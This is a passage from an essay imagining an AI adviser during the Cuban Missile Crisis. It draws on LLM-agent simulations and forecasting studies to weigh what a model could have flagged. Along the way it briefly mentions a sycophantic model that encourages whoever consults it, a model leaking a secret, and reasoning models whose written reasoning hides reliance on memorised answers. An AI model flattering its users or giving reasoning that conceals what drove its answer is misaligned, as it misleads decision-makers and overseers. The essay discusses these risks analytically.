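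*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the crisis in which language-model agents played the two governments. The agents reached a peaceful but tense settlement, as in 1962. When the researchers made the Kennedy agent a consistent hardliner, small clashes broke out on 23 and 24 October and the simulation ended in limited conflict.

This is weak evidence that Kennedy's temperament kept the peace. The researchers had asked their system to reproduce the crisis, and it added events to bring the agents back whenever they strayed from the storyline. One of its scores for similarity to the historical decisions fell only from 53.5 to 50.9 when the outcome changed from peace to fighting, so a high score would be little evidence that an agent had made the choices that mattered.

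### 27 October, with an AI adviser

Who was using the model would have mattered most on the last Saturday of the crisis. Officials drafting the reply to Khrushchev might have asked it how to accept his first letter without discussing Turkey. The model could have written an excellent letter that helped rule out discussing Turkey, an option Kennedy wanted to keep.

Kennedy might instead have asked privately what the United States would lose by removing the Jupiters. The model could have told him that they were obsolete and that missile submarines could cover the same targets, and suggested ways to reassure Turkey. But a sycophantic model might have encouraged Kennedy and the officials equally. If a model had summarized the day's debate for him, Kennedy would have read that nearly everyone opposed the trade. Payne's models never chose a concession, so it is far from certain that a model would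 have proposed the trade unprompted.

An AI adviser could have helped more with the lost U-2. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot it down without Moscow's permission, but the obvious reading at the meeting was that Moscow had escalated deliberately. If staff had asked a model for other explanations, its answer could have included an unauthorized shot. It could also have included the fact that another American U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace that day, which showed that governments do not fully control their own forces. If staff had asked only what ExComm had agreed to do after a shoot-down, the correct answer would have been to bomb the missile site.

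The length of an AI adviser's output would have been a practical problem. The models in Payne's 21 games wrote about 760,000 words, roughly three times ExComm's recorded deliberations, according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*. Nobody in the Cabinet Room could have read more than a small part of that between the news that the U-2 had been shot down and the evening meeting.

The secret assurance would have created a harder problem. If nobody told ExComm's model about it, the model would have kept advising most members on the false assumption that the Jupiters were staying. If somebody told it, it might have revealed the secret when answering another member's question. A separate model for Kennedy would have protected the secret, but fewer people could have challenged its advice.

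### What Washington did not know

The Soviets had far more in Cuba than the missiles in the photographs. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use against an invasion force or the American base at Guantánamo Bay. American intelligence found none of them. According to the Nuclear Museum, most of the Soviet soldiers wore civilian clothes and posed as agricultural specialists.

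| | What Washington believed | What the Soviets had | Could a model have flagged the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna short-range rockets | Launchers, probably without nuclear warheads | 12 nuclear warheads | Yes, because the launchers could fire either kind |
| Cruise missiles | Conventional coastal defence missiles | 80 nuclear warheads | Only by questioning the analysts' label |
| Troops | About 10,000 | Almost 43,000 | Perhaps, by estimating how many people the ships could carry |
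| Submarines | No known nuclear torpedoes | One on each of four submarines | Only as a general possibility |

The remaining six tactical warheads were bombs for aircraft.

The Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one of the nuclear torpedoes, surfaced on the night of 27 October with American ships and aircraft around it. The National Security Archive (2022) has published several accounts of what followed. Searchlights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and aircraft fired near the submarine. By one account, he thought war had started, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

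The accounts differ. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the radio officer Vadim Orlov places Savitsky's outburst before the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov avoids the question of the nuclear torpedo in his own public account. American forces were unaware of the threat. Savranskaya concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using tactical nuclear weapons more than once.

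A model given the same intelligence would have started with the same gaps. The Luna launchers would have been the easiest threat to flag, since reconnaissance photographs showed them by 25 October. The Americans already knew these launchers could fire nuclear rockets but discounted the risk. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. Even without them, the planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days. Repeating the warning about the launchers might have changed nothing. It would have been more useful to ask what evidence of warheads the photographs could have shown, and whether the invasion still made sense if the warheads were there.

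The cruise missiles would have been harder for a model to flag, because a report of a "coastal defence missile" would have given little reason for doubt. The torpedoes had left no obvious trace in the intelligence. Still, on 24 October Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Navy's plan to signal submarines with practice depth charges. If somebody had asked the model how this could go wrong, its answer might have included the possibilities that the Soviet crews had not received the signalling instructions and that they were carrying nuclear weapons.

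A model could also have pointed out gaps in the aerial surveillance of Cuba. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records a CIA official telling Kennedy that no U-2 had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October. He blamed bad weather and a wish to avoid provoking Soviet air defences. The National Security Archive records another flight on 5 September, but none over western Cuba for more than five weeks after that. With the flight log, a model could have corrected the official's first date and warned that a lack of photographs from those weeks was not evidence that the Soviets had been idle.

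It is uncertain how much the missing facts would have mattered if Kennedy had attacked. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a nuclear strike on Guantánamo likely. The National Security Archive agrees that Soviet commanders could have fired their tactical nuclear weapons, but notes that historians dispute whether they had permission. The Soviet defence minister never signed a draft order authorising them to fire, and on 27 October Moscow forbade them to do so without its approval.

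### How far the comparison holds

The crisis's peaceful end does not show that Kennedy's methods were good, because it depended partly on who was standing on B-59's stairway, which ExComm could not influence. If the captain's order had got through, historians might now be studying the same ExComm meetings to find out what went wrong.

One case also cannot show which of Kennedy's methods mattered. Scholars built theories on this crisis before they had good evidence about it, and a National Security Archive article (2024) describes political science models that "rushed in where angels feared to tread". According to the article, McNamara later rejected the idea of crisis management and wanted people to study prevention instead.

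His objection applies to this thought experiment, which begins with the missiles already in Cuba. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) quotes Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis. An AI adviser might have done more good months earlier, if someone had asked it how Moscow would react to new missiles in Turkey and American sabotage in Cuba.

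Kennedy also had more time than a leader today might get. He kept the discovery secret for six days, and on the first day McNamara guessed that it would leak within about a week. Outside analysts could now find missile sites in commercial satellite images and publish their findings within hours. Khrushchev's first letter took more than eight hours to reach Washington, whereas a leader can now post a threat instantly. A president with one day instead of six would have more reason to want a fast model and less time to have two groups develop rival plans.

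Giving today's models the papers from 16 October would not be a fair test either, because hindsight would affect their answers, as it may have affected Claude's memo on Iran. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose answers had probably appeared in their training. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap overall, but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Models trained to reason had larger gaps than the others, even though their written reasoning rarely mentioned anything later than the cutoff. If such a model recommended a blockade, a reader could not tell from its reasoning whether it had worked out the answer or remembered it.

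A model trained only on older text would avoid this problem, and a few exist. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on English writing from 1831 to 1930. They did best at assigning high probabilities to authentic answers from the period, but were much worse than commercial models at writing their own answers. None of the models tested, including the commercial ones, was fully persuasive in representing the past. A similar model with a cutoff in September 1962 would have no information about the blockade, but it might be too weak to reveal much about the advisers that governments use now.

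Researchers could instead disguise the crisis by changing the countries, the weapons and the order of events. A strong model might still recognise it, so after it gives its recommendation, researchers could ask it which historical case the scenario resembles.

Models are also trained on myths about the crisis. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, has been in print since 1969, so a model may have learned his version as well as Stern's corrections. If a president today asked what President Kennedy would do, a model that relied on the memoir might advise standing firm and ignoring the adversary's harder demand. Before accepting the comparison, the president's staff should ask the model what President Kennedy promised about the missiles in Turkey.
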